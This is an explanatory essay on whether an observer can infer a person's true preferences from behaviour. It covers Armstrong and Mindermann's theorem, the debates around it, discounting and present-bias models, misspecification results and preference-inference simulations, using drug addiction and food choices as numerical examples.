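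Program lengths depend on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the single symbol 0 stands for the sensible pair and every other pair takes a very long program. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring a "reasonable" one, in which the instructions that turn one pair into another add no more than a constant c to its length. They rely on intuition to decide how small c should be. Their reviewer objected that the draft gave no upper limit for c, and that the number of pairs counted as simplest grows exponentially with c.

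The size of c also matters when lengths are converted into probabilities. If each extra bit halves the probability, an explanation that is 100 bits shorter than another is about 10³⁰ times as likely, even when both are about a million bits long. An observer who follows the simplicity prior might therefore firmly reject a degenerate pair that is only slightly longer than the sensible one. To show that simplicity misleads the observer, Armstrong and Mindermann need the sensible pair to be longer.

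They also considered other measures of simplicity. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not help, because the indifferent planner runs about as fast as the policy itself. The greedy planner seems slower because it has to check every action against the policy, but it can take a shortcut if it can read the reward function's code. Another suggestion is to require the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. This excludes all three degenerate pairs, each of which has one trivial half, but other pairs can split the complexity more evenly. For the two-state user, the planner could ignore the scores in withdrawal and be greedy when the user is well, with a reward function that gives 1 for abstaining when well and 0 for everything else.

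### Whether the sensible explanation is more complex

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that sensible pairs are more complex than degenerate ones. Their arguments are largely qualitative, because a formal proof would need a formal definition of "sensible", and such a definition would probably solve the whole problem.

Armstrong and Mindermann first argue that a sensible pair contains detailed information about a person's mistakes. In the two-state example, the sensible pair implies that the user loses 2 points every time they buy in withdrawal and nothing when they are well. The indifferent and greedy pairs imply that the user never makes a mistake, and the anti-greedy pair implies a loss of 1 at every step. For a real person, the sensible pair would be far longer. They give the example of anchoring, in which an irrelevant number affects how much people will pay. In one experiment, the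 last digits of people's social security numbers changed their offers for goods. A full description would have to specify how large the effect is for each person and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

Judgements about what is rational also vary. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a comparison of American and Indian participants, who explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They also cite a study of the Allais paradox, two choices between gambles in which many people's answers break the usual rules of rational choice. Participants disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. If which pair counts as sensible depends on who is judging and how the question is put to them, then describing a sensible pair takes information that the heroin user's behaviour does not contain. Philosophers and economists have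 also looked for a simple way to derive people's preferences from their behaviour, and none has found one.

The reviewer thought the conclusion was probably true but needed more rigorous support. These arguments show that a sensible account of a person is complicated, but it is less clear that such an account is more complicated than the shortest program that reproduces everything the person does.

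### The comparison with physics

Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI safety researcher, made this criticism in 2019, arguing that the same reasoning would show that simplicity cannot help physicists find the laws of nature. Physicists explain the history of the universe by combining laws with initial conditions, as Armstrong and Mindermann explain a policy by combining a planner with a reward function. Degenerate explanations are easy to construct in physics too. The universe might start as an empty void, with a single law that everything in its history then happens, or the initial conditions might contain the entire history, with laws that do nothing. Physicists have also searched for a long time without complete success, and the true laws are complicated. But few philosophers of science would conclude that Occam's razor is insufficient for physics.

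Kokotajlo then suggested that the sensible pair might be the simplest way to generate the person's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann's proofs do not rule this out. If the million-bit program above were the sensible pair, the degenerate pairs built from it would be slightly longer, and so less probable under a simplicity prior. A human brain produces very complicated behaviour, so even the simplest explanation of it will be complicated. Kokotajlo did not believe the suggestion, but he thought the paper gave little reason to reject it.

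Armstrong replied that people find it easy to separate someone's wants from their mistakes because they have a theory of mind, the ability to understand other people's thoughts and feelings. He considered this an example of Moravec's paradox, the observation that many abilities people use without effort are very hard to program. A programmer could exclude the three degenerate pairs with only two bits of information, but other strange pairs would take their place. A programmer who excluded them all would have specified the sensible pair by hand.

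Armstrong also developed the argument about mistakes. A sensible pair lets an observer calculate both the policy and the size of every mistake, so its description must be at least as long as the shortest description of both together. Unless the mistakes follow from the policy in some simple way, the sensible pair is therefore more complex than the policy. Kokotajlo answered that this assumed what Armstrong was trying to prove. Armstrong accepted that a simple derivation might exist, but regarded the failure to find one as evidence against it.

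Kokotajlo seems to be right about the logic. If the shortest program for someone's behaviour already applies a planner to a reward function, the information about mistakes adds almost no length. Armstrong himself noted that if n programs of the relevant length generate the policy, it takes log₂(n) bits to pick out the right one, which is 10 bits for 1,024 programs. The failure of past searches is also weak evidence, because nobody has had a complete record of a person's policy or a general method for finding the shortest program that produces it.

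Armstrong's point about negation is harder to answer. Occam's razor cannot reliably distinguish a sensible pair from one in which both the planner and the reward function have the opposite sign. Kokotajlo replied that someone could invert the parts of any scientific theory so that the changes cancel out, and that scientists would prefer the original because it is simpler. With preferences, though, it may be unclear which version is the original. A program that looks for the highest score differs from one that looks for the lowest by one comparison sign. A table that gives 1 for abstaining and −1 for buying heroin is as long as a table with the signs reversed. Even if the sensible pair were as simple as any other, its opposite could be equally simple.

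Rohin Shah, who joined the exchange, added that predicting behaviour does not require separating a planner from a reward function. A degenerate explanation of a heroin user predicts every purchase correctly. The separation matters when an AI tries to serve the user's wants better than the user does. Physicists need something similar when they ask what would have happened in other circumstances. Kokotajlo's example was whether publishing nuclear launch codes on the internet would have led to a launch. If the only law is that the actual history happens, changing the initial conditions changes nothing, so the theory wrongly implies that publishing the codes would have been safe. Shah suspected that simplicity alone might not be enough for physicists here either.

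His point about prediction holds for an observer who knows the entire policy, but real observers see only part of it. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) examines which actions remain possible when the environment changes, for agents whose behaviour fits several different models of the world. An observer who has only seen a heroin user buy from one dealer may be unable to predict what happens when the dealer disappears without some account of the user's beliefs and desires.

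### Explanations that make the same predictions

Armstrong returned to the comparison with physics in *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*. He imagined a theory in which invisible angels push particles around in exact agreement with general relativity. No experiment could distinguish this theory from Einstein's, so the relative probability of the two never changes. This does not matter for prediction, because a physicist could use either. Two theories of a person's preferences can also predict exactly the same behaviour, but an AI acting on one could do something very different from an AI acting on the other.

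A comment on *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* illustrates this with coffee and heroin. An AI watching someone drink coffee every morning might conclude that they would rather not drink it, but do so because of some limitation, such as being unable to wake up without it. Another AI might notice that the same person would be happy after trying heroin and would then seek more, so it could conclude that they want heroin and are mistaken to avoid it. Each theory can predict everything the person does if it includes a suitable account of their irrationality.

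Simplicity may favour a third theory, that people are always fully rational. Armstrong says this is the simplest explanation of human behaviour, but he regards it as plainly wrong. Kokotajlo was less sure that simplicity misleads. He described a person who claims to care about the poor but gives little, and gives it conspicuously. The person may care about the poor and have a complicated set of failings, or may simply want others to think that they care. Many people would accept the second, simpler explanation. If they applied the same reasoning to a heroin user who says they want to stop, they might conclude that the user wants heroin and says otherwise to please people. The example does not settle whether that conclusion is correct or does the user an injustice, which is the original dispute about addiction.

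Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, proved a related result about people who misperceive how their choices turn out. In their model, a person repeatedly chooses between options that succeed or fail, and learns from experience. The observer sees the choices but not the outcomes. Suppose heroin turns out well for one person on 30% of occasions, but they mistake half of the bad occasions for good ones. To them, it will seem to turn out well on 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 65% of occasions. Suppose a second person perceives every outcome correctly, and heroin turns out well for them on 65% of occasions. If the two start with the same beliefs and choose in the same way, every possible sequence of choices is equally likely for both, so watching for longer never changes the observer's odds on which of them it is watching.

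An observer that can intervene may do better. If the observer makes an option fail many times in a row, a person who perceives failures correctly will abandon that option. Someone with confirmation bias, who tends to see success where they expect it, may keep choosing it. The test can miss other kinds of misperception. For example, a person who only overlooks successes will still see the forced failures and abandon the option. Biechy and colleagues leave open whether an observer could detect confirmation bias just by watching.

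These interventions do not overcome Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, because the observer in the theorem already knows how the person would respond to any test. Biechy and colleagues make progress by assuming they know how people learn and choose, apart from one possible distortion. Even a substantial assumption about the planner can leave much about a person's preferences unknown. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* shows that if a person is learning to act well, so that their average regret shrinks towards zero, an observer can in general identify only their preferred action in each state, not how they rank the alternatives.

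### Whether there is a true pair to find

So far the argument has treated a heroin user as having one true reward function that an observer might miss. Armstrong does not think such a function exists as a natural fact about the world. In his reply to Kokotajlo, he described dividing a person into a planner and a reward function as taking an intentional stance. This is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for treating something as if it had beliefs and desires because this helps to predict it. Armstrong takes this stance to find preferences that an AI could satisfy. Shah said he would be astonished if people really had a reward in their heads that they were trying to maximise.

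Kokotajlo expected that better theories of the brain would explain behaviour through many components, and that people would then debate which of them an AI should serve and which it should try to improve on. For a heroin user, these might include craving, habit, fear of withdrawal and plans for the future. Assigning the plans to the reward function and the craving to the planner would then be a decision about how to treat the person. Two observers who agreed on every fact about the user's brain could still decide differently.

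A single reward function may also be the wrong way to represent a person's values. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) objects that revealed preferences mix values with addiction, social pressure and impulse purchases, and that a ranking of options does not record why anyone holds it. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) criticises AI researchers for assuming, without considering alternatives, that behaviour reveals a person's values. In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2025) argues that assuming a utility function is itself a normative commitment. He relies on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that some human values have no common measure. A heroin user might value both relief from pain and being a dependable parent, with no correct rate of exchange between them, so any rate built into a reward function would be invented.

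Philosophers dispute Berlin's view, and an AI that accepts it still faces trade-offs when it has to help the user. Spizzirri acknowledges that a system can keep several values separate only until it must act, when it has to weigh them, choose arbitrarily or ask a person. So even if there is no true reward function, the AI or a person must still choose between, say, making heroin safer to obtain and making it harder to obtain.

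Spizzirri, like Armstrong and Mindermann, compares the problem to David Hume's argument that facts about how things are cannot by themselves establish how things ought to be. The comparison is only partly apt. Whether an AI ought to help someone stop using heroin is the kind of question Hume had in mind, but whether the person wants to stop may be a question about their mind that has a factual answer, even if their behaviour does not reveal it. Armstrong and Mindermann allow for this possibility, since two people with identical policies could make their choices through different internal processes, which might show what each of them wants.

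## What can be recovered when the planner is partly known

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that if an observer assumes nothing about how a heroin user makes choices, the user's behaviour is compatible with any reward function. But observers usually have some idea of how people choose. They may think the user is fully rational, or gives too much weight to the present, and this can be enough to recover part of the reward function. How much they recover depends on where the ambiguity comes from.

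### Three sources of ambiguity

One source of ambiguity is the scale of the rewards. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, doesn't change what an optimal person would choose. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) compares this to the choice between dollars and cents. An observer can remove this ambiguity by fixing the scale, for example by scoring the worst state 0 and the best state 1.

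Ambiguity also arises when an observer has seen the person in too few environments. Amin and Singh describe an agent in a maze that always takes the shortest path to a square x. It may care only about x, or it may also get a smaller reward from a square y on the way. An experimenter can find out by moving the walls. If the agent settles for y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4 steps away, it values both, and the distances indicate how much. Similarly, an observer who has only seen a user buy from a dealer next door does not know whether the user would cross the city for heroin, or switch to methadone if a clinic opened nearby.

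The remaining source is the unknown planner, or unknown irrationality. Amin and Singh leave this out because they assume the agent always acts optimally.

Given that assumption, they proved that an experimenter who can design any environment needs very few of them. Suppose there are 64 states. The experimenter first pairs the states and lets the agent either stay in one or move to the other. Each experiment halves the number of candidates for the best state, so six experiments find it, and six more find the worst in the same way. For each of the other 62 states, the experimenter then offers a choice between staying there and taking a gamble between the best state and the worst. If the agent turns down a 50% chance of the best state but accepts a 75% chance, the state is worth between 0.5 and 0.75 on a scale where the worst state is 0 and the best is 1. Each new round of gambles halves this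 range for all 62 states at once, so seven rounds measure every state to within 1%, for a total of 19 experiments. The number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of d/ε, where d is the number of states and ε is the acceptable error.

Amin and Singh consider such an all-powerful experimenter unrealistic, so they also simulated one who could only build walls in a ten-by-ten maze. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. With a single maze, even the best of the standard methods they tried was off by more than 5 on the value of at least one square. A series of mazes was effective when each was chosen to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible.

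None of this helps when the irrationality is unknown. Suppose craving makes someone choose heroin in every pairing, whatever they want. The method would give heroin the top score of 1. If someone always chose the worse option, the method would score a state worth 0.8 at 0.2. More experiments would only make these wrong answers more precise. To do better, an observer needs a specific idea of how the person errs. Present bias is one of the most studied ideas for addiction.

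### Discounting and present bias

Most models of choice over time give less weight to rewards that arrive later. In exponential discounting, a reward t days away has weight γᵗ, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 called the discount factor. If γ is 0.9, each extra day of delay removes a tenth of the weight, whether the wait begins today or next year. Exponential discounting is the only form of discounting in which a person never abandons a plan merely because time has passed.

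In hyperbolic discounting, a reward t days away has weight 1/(1 + kt), where k measures impatience. If k is 1, delaying a reward from today to tomorrow halves its weight, from 1 to 1/2, but delaying it from day seven to day eight reduces its weight by only a ninth, from 1/8 to 1/9.

Economists often use a simpler version called beta-delta discounting. An immediate reward has weight 1, and a reward t days away has weight βδᵗ. The δ is an ordinary discount factor, and β measures present bias and is unrelated to the rationality constant in the Boltzmann rule. There is no present bias if β is 1, while a β of 0.5 halves the weight of every delayed reward.

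*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) illustrates the consequences with a gym example. Buying a membership scores −1, exercising at the next step scores −16, and enjoying the benefits one step later scores 30. For a hyperbolic discounter with k = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, which is better than going home for 0. But once the person has paid, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better.

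When people's preferences change over time, their behavior depends on how they deal with those changes. A naive person buys a gym membership but then doesn't exercise. A sophisticated person predicts that they wouldn't exercise, so they don't buy one. A resolute person buys one and exercises because they stick to the plan that was best at the start. All three have the same reward function and discounting, so an observer who knows both still needs to know which type a person is to predict what they will do.

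### Three people who use a drug today

Suppose that using a drug brings enjoyment now and a harm of 10 later. Person A gets an enjoyment of 6 and gives all future outcomes half weight. Person B gets an enjoyment of 11 and has no bias. Person C also has no bias, but C's enjoyment is 11 at the moment of use and 6 when C considers it in advance. An observer sees whether each person uses the drug today, then asks them to choose for next week.

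| Person | Value of using today | Value, seen from today, of using next week | Choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 − 0.5 × 10 = 1 | 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 10 = −2 | Uses today, abstains next week |
| B | 11 − 10 = 1 | 11 − 10 = 1 | Uses both times |
| C | 11 − 10 = 1 | 6 − 10 = −4 | Uses today, abstains next week |

All three use the drug today and would do so every time the observer repeated that test. The question about next week distinguishes B from the other two. If the observer knows the cost is 10 and assumes enjoyment is the same at both times, A's two answers prove that A is biased. Using today means the enjoyment is more than 10β, and abstaining next week means it is less than 10, so β must be below 1.

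C gives the same two answers without any bias, because the assumption about enjoyment is false for C. To tell A from C, the observer needs a choice that they would make differently, such as one about a good other than the drug. Offered 6 units of that good now or 10 later, A takes the 6, because the later 10 is worth only 5 to A, while C waits for the 10. This test works only if A is impatient about everything, because someone impatient only about the drug would also wait and would look like C. An offer to lock the drug away next week, as in commitment experiments, would not help, since A and C would both accept it.

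The difference between A, B and C matters to a helper. Without the bias, A would value using the drug at 6 − 10 = −4, so A is better off abstaining, while B is better off using. For C, using is worth 1 if the helper counts the enjoyment at the moment of use and −4 if it counts the enjoyment as C sees it in advance. An observer who has identified C correctly still has to choose between these two values.

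### When the assumed planner is slightly wrong

No model of a person is exactly right, so it matters how much errors in the model distort the inferred reward function. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) studied an observer who has unlimited data but uses the wrong model. They asked when the inferred reward function is still guaranteed to have the same best policies as the true one, and when it is guaranteed to rank all policies in the same order.

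A model of perfect optimality leaves no room for error, but the Boltzmann model leaves some. An observer using the Boltzmann model can still identify the best policies if and only if the person takes every action sometimes and the best action most often. Suppose someone would rather abstain from heroin. If craving leads them to buy it on 40% of days, the observer correctly concludes that abstaining is better. If they buy it on 60% of days, the observer concludes the opposite. The inference therefore fails when addiction becomes a problem, which is when a person usually does what they would rather not do.

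Recovering the full ranking is harder than identifying the best option. The only error that the Boltzmann model tolerates here is a wrong value for the rationality constant. Suppose a person values abstaining at 2, methadone at 1 and heroin at 0, but craving leads them to abstain 50% of the time, choose heroin 30% of the time and choose methadone 20% of the time. An observer using the Boltzmann model would correctly identify abstaining as the best option but would rank heroin above methadone. An AI that used this ranking would supply heroin whenever abstaining was impossible.

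Nearly every model also fails if the observer assumes the wrong discount factor or is wrong about how actions lead to outcomes. Skalse and Abate found in 2024 that even a tiny error of this kind can have a large effect in the worst case, contrary to what they had presumed in 2023. They measured the distance between two reward functions on a scale where 0 means that both rank all policies identically, 1 means that they rank them in opposite orders, and 0.5 means roughly that they are unrelated. However small the error in the discount factor, the observer cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the inferred reward function and the true one.

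For example, suppose a drug works like a loan, giving a bonus of 90 today and a penalty of 100 tomorrow. For a person with a discount factor of 0.9, these cancel, since 90 − 0.9 × 100 = 0. The person behaves the same whether or not their reward function contains this loan, so an observer cannot infer it from their behaviour. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.91 values the same loan at −1. If the bonus and penalty are a thousand times larger, they still cancel for the person, but the observer values them at −1,000, which could outweigh everything else in the reward function.

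Mistakes about outcomes have the same effect. Suppose a clean dose is worth 1 and a contaminated dose is worth −9. If 10% of doses are contaminated, the average value is zero. An observer who believes that 11% are contaminated calculates an average of −0.1, and this error also grows without limit as the rewards are scaled up.

Small errors in recorded behaviour can be just as damaging. Someone who slightly prefers heroin might buy it on 50.1% of days, and someone with the opposite preference on 49.9%. Their behaviour is almost identical, but their reward functions are as far apart as possible. Skalse and Abate proved that no model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward function can rule out such errors.

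These results seem to conflict with those of Hong and colleagues, who found that a slightly wrong model causes limited error. Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues measured error by the numerical difference between two sets of scores. That difference can be tiny even when the two sets rank every policy in opposite orders. They also object to the assumption that a single reward function fits the data best, which is rarely true.

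But these are worst-case results. They require a discount factor that makes a difference in the environment, and they allow any reward function. They might not hold if the observer could rule out reward functions in which a very large gain now is followed by a very large loss later. Skalse and Abate suggest restricting the reward functions in some such way, provided the true one is still allowed. This seems reasonable in many settings, but it is harder to justify for heroin, because many people think heroin brings a large gain now and a large loss later.

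### A known bias can still hide the reward

In work on non-exponential discounting, Skalse and Abate studied an observer who knows exactly how a person discounts the future and whether the person is naive, sophisticated or resolute. They added Boltzmann noise to each type. They also required the situation to end after a limited number of steps, because hyperbolic weights (1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on) add up to infinity over an endless future.

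They found that even this observer usually cannot work out what the person would do if they discounted differently. For any reward function, there is another that produces exactly the same behaviour in the biased person but different best policies for the same person without the bias. This holds in nearly every environment, as long as the biased and unbiased versions of the person give different weights to a reward one step away.

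Compare person A with a person D, who also halves all future outcomes but gets an enjoyment of only 1 from the drug and suffers no later harm. Using today is worth 6 − 5 = 1 to A and 1 − 0 = 1 to D, so they use the drug equally often. Without the bias, using would have a net value of −4 for A and 1 for D. An AI designed to serve their unbiased wants would have to treat them differently, but it could not distinguish them by how often they use the drug, even if it knew that both halve future outcomes.

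The observer can use the question about next week to tell A from D only by assuming that choosing in advance brings no reward of its own. Using next week is worth −2 to A and 0.5 to D, but if D felt 2.5 worth of shame whenever they planned to use, the value would fall to −2, the same as A's. The theorem allows a reward function to score any action in any state, including making a plan. To learn more, the observer has to specify in advance which things can affect a person's rewards.

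### Discount factors in economics

Economists reached a similar conclusion earlier, in work on dynamic discrete choice models, which describe people who repeatedly choose from a few options and take the future into account. John Rust (1994), in *Structural Estimation of Markov Decision Processes*, showed that choice data alone do not identify such a model. Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, showed that an economist must assume a discount factor and a distribution for the unobserved influences on choice, and fix the value of one option, to recover the other rewards from the data. An economist who assumed a different discount factor could find different rewards that fit the same data perfectly.

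Suppose that using heroin causes a later harm of 10 and that a user buys it on 73% of days. Under the Boltzmann rule with the rationality constant at 1, buying must be worth 1 more than not buying. The user's enjoyment is then 1 if they ignore the future, or 10 if they have a discount factor of 0.9, since 10 − 0.9 × 10 = 1. An economist who sees only the purchases cannot tell whether the user gets little from heroin and ignores the harm, or gets a lot from it and takes the harm into account.

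The usual solution is an exclusion restriction, which assumes that something affects the future consequences of a choice but not its immediate reward. Suppose that otherwise identical users have access to a treatment that reduces the later harm from 10 to 5, and that they buy on 95% of days. This implies that buying is worth about 3 more to them than not buying, compared with 1 more for users without the treatment. If the treatment does not change today's enjoyment, the fall of 5 in the later harm explains the whole rise of 2. The discount factor is then 2/5 = 0.4, and the enjoyment is 1 + 0.4 × 10 = 5.

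The answer depends on the restriction being correct. If access to treatment also relieves worry, which raises today's enjoyment by 1, only the other 1 comes from the smaller future harm. The discount factor is then 0.2, and the enjoyment without treatment is 3. The purchases are the same in both cases, so we can't tell from them whether the worry exists.

Real models are harder because the later harm depends on the person's later choices, which depend on the discount factor. Magnac and Thesmar's restriction applies to a quantity that mixes present rewards with expected future ones. In *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2020), Jaap Abbring and Øystein Daljord argued that this restriction is hard to interpret, and instead restricted the immediate reward itself. Restrictions of this kind are easier to assess, but they may leave more than one discount factor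 possible. Present bias adds another unknown, so it requires more restrictions.

Suitable restrictions are hard to find in addiction. Past use changes a person's future health, but it also changes how the next dose feels, through tolerance and withdrawal. A change in the law may alter both later penalties and the risk of buying today. An economist who claims that something affects only the future is also making a claim about the user's present rewards, which the economist is trying to infer.

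### People who are still learning

All the models so far treat a person's way of choosing as fixed. But people learn from experience, and their early choices may be mistakes they later correct. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* gives the example of a film service whose user is still discovering which genres they like. It compares two assumptions about the learner and finds that they allow very different conclusions.

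The weaker assumption is that the person's average regret shrinks towards zero. In general, this lets an observer learn only which action the person prefers. The observer can guess that the person's latest action is the best one. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the total loss from acting on these guesses is at most 1 more than the person's own. The observer may not learn what the other actions are worth, because someone who always takes the same action has no regret whether that action is the only one worth anything or all actions are equally good.

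The stronger assumption is that the person's estimates of the rewards become accurate and their choices approach the Boltzmann rule. The less popular options then become informative. Suppose someone divides their evenings between three activities in the proportions 70%, 20% and 10%. If the rationality constant is 1, the first activity is worth ln(0.7/0.2) = 1.25 more than the second, and the second is worth ln(0.2/0.1) = 0.69 more than the third. Early mistakes matter less as observations accumulate. If the person learns fast enough, a hundred times as much data reduces the average error to roughly a tenth.

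This method needs the person to have tried every option, and its guaranteed accuracy is worse when some option is rarely tried. If someone has almost never tried treatment, the estimate of what treatment is worth to them may be very poor. Both assumptions also require that experience eventually leads people to what is good for them. The regret of someone who keeps buying heroin against their own interest does not shrink, so the first result does not apply to them. An observer who applied it anyway would conclude that heroin was the best option, because the person settled on it.

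### Exposing a bias by intervening

Experience can also entrench a mistake. In Biechy and colleagues' model, people without confirmation bias lose less and less on each choice as they learn. A person with confirmation bias may keep choosing an inferior option forever, because they see each failure as a success and grow more confident. Biechy and colleagues proved that the chance of this is greater than zero, but not that it is large.

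They also worked out when forced failures expose the bias. In their model, the more a person expects success, the less likely they are to notice a failure. For example, if the chance of noticing were the square of the expected failure rate, someone who expects an option to fail one time in ten would notice 1% of its failures.

If this expectation is as firm as one based on ten past results, the person has at most a 10% chance of ever noticing a failure, however many the observer arranges. After 20 arranged failures, a biased person who has noticed none of them expects the option to succeed about 97% of the time, while an unbiased person who started with the same belief expects 30%. If the alternative succeeds half the time, the unbiased person will probably switch to it and the biased person probably won't, so the next choice alone will probably be enough for the observer to tell which kind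 of person they are watching.

This verdict is guaranteed to be reliable only if the person is very confident at the start. With the same illustrative numbers, an error rate below 6% requires someone who initially expects the option to succeed about 99% of the time. Biechy and colleagues give a formula for how many failures are then enough, and describe a gentler version of the test in which the observer never overrides the person's choices.

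But the test compares only two explanations, and a heroin user may fit neither. If an experimenter replaced the drug with an inert substance, a user who noticed every failure but acted on craving might keep buying it, and the test would classify that user as having confirmation bias. The test also measures whether people perceive outcomes correctly, so a user who passed it might still be buying heroin against their own interest.

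## Simulations: algorithms that infer preferences and biases together

An observer can infer what a person wants and how they choose at the same time. It can consider many possible people, each with different wants, beliefs and biases, and calculate how likely each would be to do what the observed person did. Researchers have mostly tested this approach on simulated people, whose wants are known because the researchers programmed them.

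### A donut store on the way to a cafe

Evans and colleagues describe each possible person by what they want, what they believe, how noisily they choose, how steeply they discount the future, and whether they are naive or sophisticated about their own changes of mind. Their algorithm first treats every value within a set range as equally likely. It then applies Bayes' rule, so a combination of values becomes more probable if it predicts the observed actions well.

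In one example, a person walks across a small grid to find lunch. The grid has a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut store. One branch, D1, is near the start, and the other, D2, is beside the direct route to the cafe. Each place gives one reward on arrival and another a step later, so a meal can be pleasant at first and regretted afterwards.

For illustration, suppose that a donut gives 6 on arrival and −4 a step later, while the cafe gives nothing on arrival and 8 a step later. Without discounting, the cafe is worth 8 and a donut only 2. With hyperbolic discounting and k = 1, the options look like this from the start:

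| Plan | Steps to get there | Value at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Donut at D1 | 3 | 6/4 − 4/5 = 0.70 |
| Donut at D2 | 5 | 6/6 − 4/7 = 0.43 |
| Cafe by the direct route | 7 | 8/9 = 0.89 |
| Cafe by a detour that avoids D2 | 9 | 8/11 = 0.73 |

Alice, who is naive, sets off for the cafe by the direct route. At the door of D2, a donut is worth 6 − 4/2 = 4 to her and the cafe only 8/4 = 2, so she goes in. Beth has the same preferences but is sophisticated. She foresees that she would go into D2 if she took the direct route, so she takes the detour. If there were no detour, she would go straight to D1.

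Alice's walk is strange for a consistent person, who would have gone to D1 if she wanted a donut and walked past D2 if she wanted the cafe. The algorithm therefore infers that either Alice's choices are very noisy or she is naive. If she is naive, then with the numbers above, the cafe must be worth more than 6.3 to her, or she would have gone to D1, and less than 16, or she would have resisted D2.

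False beliefs can explain the same walks. Alice may not have known that D1 was open. If the noodle shop was closed, Beth may have headed there thinking it was open, then settled for the cafe. The algorithm assigns a probability to each of these explanations and to temptation.

In the case most relevant to addiction, Evans and colleagues gave the algorithm three walks by one person, who ate donuts on two of them and took Beth's detour to the cafe on the other. The algorithm assigned a probability of 0.59 that this person prefers the cafe. A version that did not account for present bias inferred that the person prefers donuts and treated the cafe visit as noise.

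A probability of 0.59 is only slightly better than even odds, and it depends on the prior. It rose when Evans and colleagues gave high noise a lower prior probability. Still, the result conflicts with the Boltzmann rule that people value what they choose most often. By the same reasoning, a person who uses heroin on most days but sometimes takes a longer route home to avoid a dealer might prefer not to use it.

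The inference works partly because the algorithm assigns rewards only to places to eat. Without that restriction, a liking for long walks could also explain Beth's detour. Skalse and Abate reached a more pessimistic conclusion about known biases because they allowed a reward for any action in any state.

### What human judges made of the same walks

Alice and Beth are invented, so Evans and colleagues compared the algorithm's conclusions with those of human judges. In their first experiment, 120 people each saw one of the two routes. They had already seen two walks that suggested a preference for the cafe, and they knew that the walker had accurate information. They rated four explanations from 1 to 3. For Alice's route, the explanations were that the donut tempted her, she wanted variety, she preferred donuts, or the cafe was too far away. For Beth's, they were that she was avoiding temptation,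 wanted variety, liked the walk, or meant to try the noodle shop. On average, people rated temptation highest for Alice's route and avoiding temptation highest for Beth's.

The earlier walks made this fairly easy, because they gave the judges reason to think that the walker preferred the cafe. In a second experiment, participants were not shown those walks or told whether the walker's beliefs were accurate. In their own words, 31 people explained Alice's route and 40 explained Beth's. They mentioned false beliefs and plain preferences more often than temptation. The algorithm also ranked those explanations higher, because temptation produces these routes only if the rewards fall within a narrow range. Evans and colleagues report that the three leading kinds of explanation were the same for people and the algorithm. This was a weak test, since there were only four categories, including "other".

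In the third experiment, 50 people saw the three walks with two donut meals and one cafe meal. Evans and colleagues say that a majority (54%) thought the walker preferred the cafe, which is close to the algorithm's 59%. But 54% of 50 is only 27 people, and 50 coin tosses would give a split at least that uneven about two-thirds of the time. The result is better evidence against the idea that everyone assumes people prefer what they choose most often, because about half of the participants did not assume this.

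These experiments suggest that the algorithm's explanations of a walk to lunch roughly match those of ordinary people, but cannot show that either are right about what the walker wants. Evans and colleagues acknowledge this and say that finding a different standard is a priority for later work. Human judgement is a reasonable standard when the temptation is as familiar as donuts, but people disagree about whether heroin users want heroin.

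### A person with two reward functions

In a model with present bias, a helper still has to decide whether to serve the preferences a person has when making a plan or the ones they have when abandoning it. *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* (Peysakhovich, 2019) uses a model that seems to avoid this decision. It gives a person two reward functions, one for a fast, automatic "system 1" and one for a slow, deliberate "system 2".

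His example is a dieter who chooses between a donut and a kale smoothie. The donut has a reward of 1 under system 1 and −1 under system 2, while the kale has a reward of 0 under system 1 and 1 under system 2. Choosing the kale takes self-control, which carries a penalty of ψ for each unit of system 1 reward the person gives up. The person chooses the option with the highest system 2 reward after subtracting this penalty. If ψ is 3, the kale is worth 1 − 3 = −2 and the donut −1, so the person eats the donut.

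The choice changes if the person decides today what to eat tomorrow. Suppose a day's delay multiplies system 1's rewards by 0.6 and system 2's by 0.99. The kale is then worth 0.99 − 3 × 0.6 = −0.81 and the donut −0.99, so the person commits to the kale. With these discount factors, anyone whose ψ is between 2 and 3.3 eats a donut today and plans to eat kale tomorrow.

Peysakhovich then placed the donut and the kale on a grid and simulated people who walked to one or the other. An ordinary IRL algorithm, which assumes that people are rational, inferred that these people like donuts. It had plenty of data and the correct discount factors, but the simulated people ate the donut whenever they started near it, which rational people would do only if its reward were positive. An assistant that relied on this result would offer a donut to someone who, by system 2's scores, would be better off with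 nothing.

Algorithms that used the correct two-system model inferred that only system 1 likes donuts. Peysakhovich also tested what happens if the model is slightly wrong, using two versions of the person that calculate the cost of control differently. The "naive" version calculates the cost at each step as if the person will follow system 1 from the next step on, so naive people keep far away from the donut. The "sophisticated" version bases the cost on what the person will actually do, so sophisticated people pass one step away from the donut. The sophisticated algorithm ranked the rewards correctly even for naive people, but the naive algorithm was as wrong about sophisticated people as the rational algorithm was.

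His equations also show that a person of the naive type behaves exactly like a rational person whose reward is system 2's score minus the cost of control. The rational algorithm could not find this rational explanation because it could assign rewards only to the donut and the kale. If it could have assigned rewards to every step, it could have modeled the person as rational and averse to walking away from donuts.

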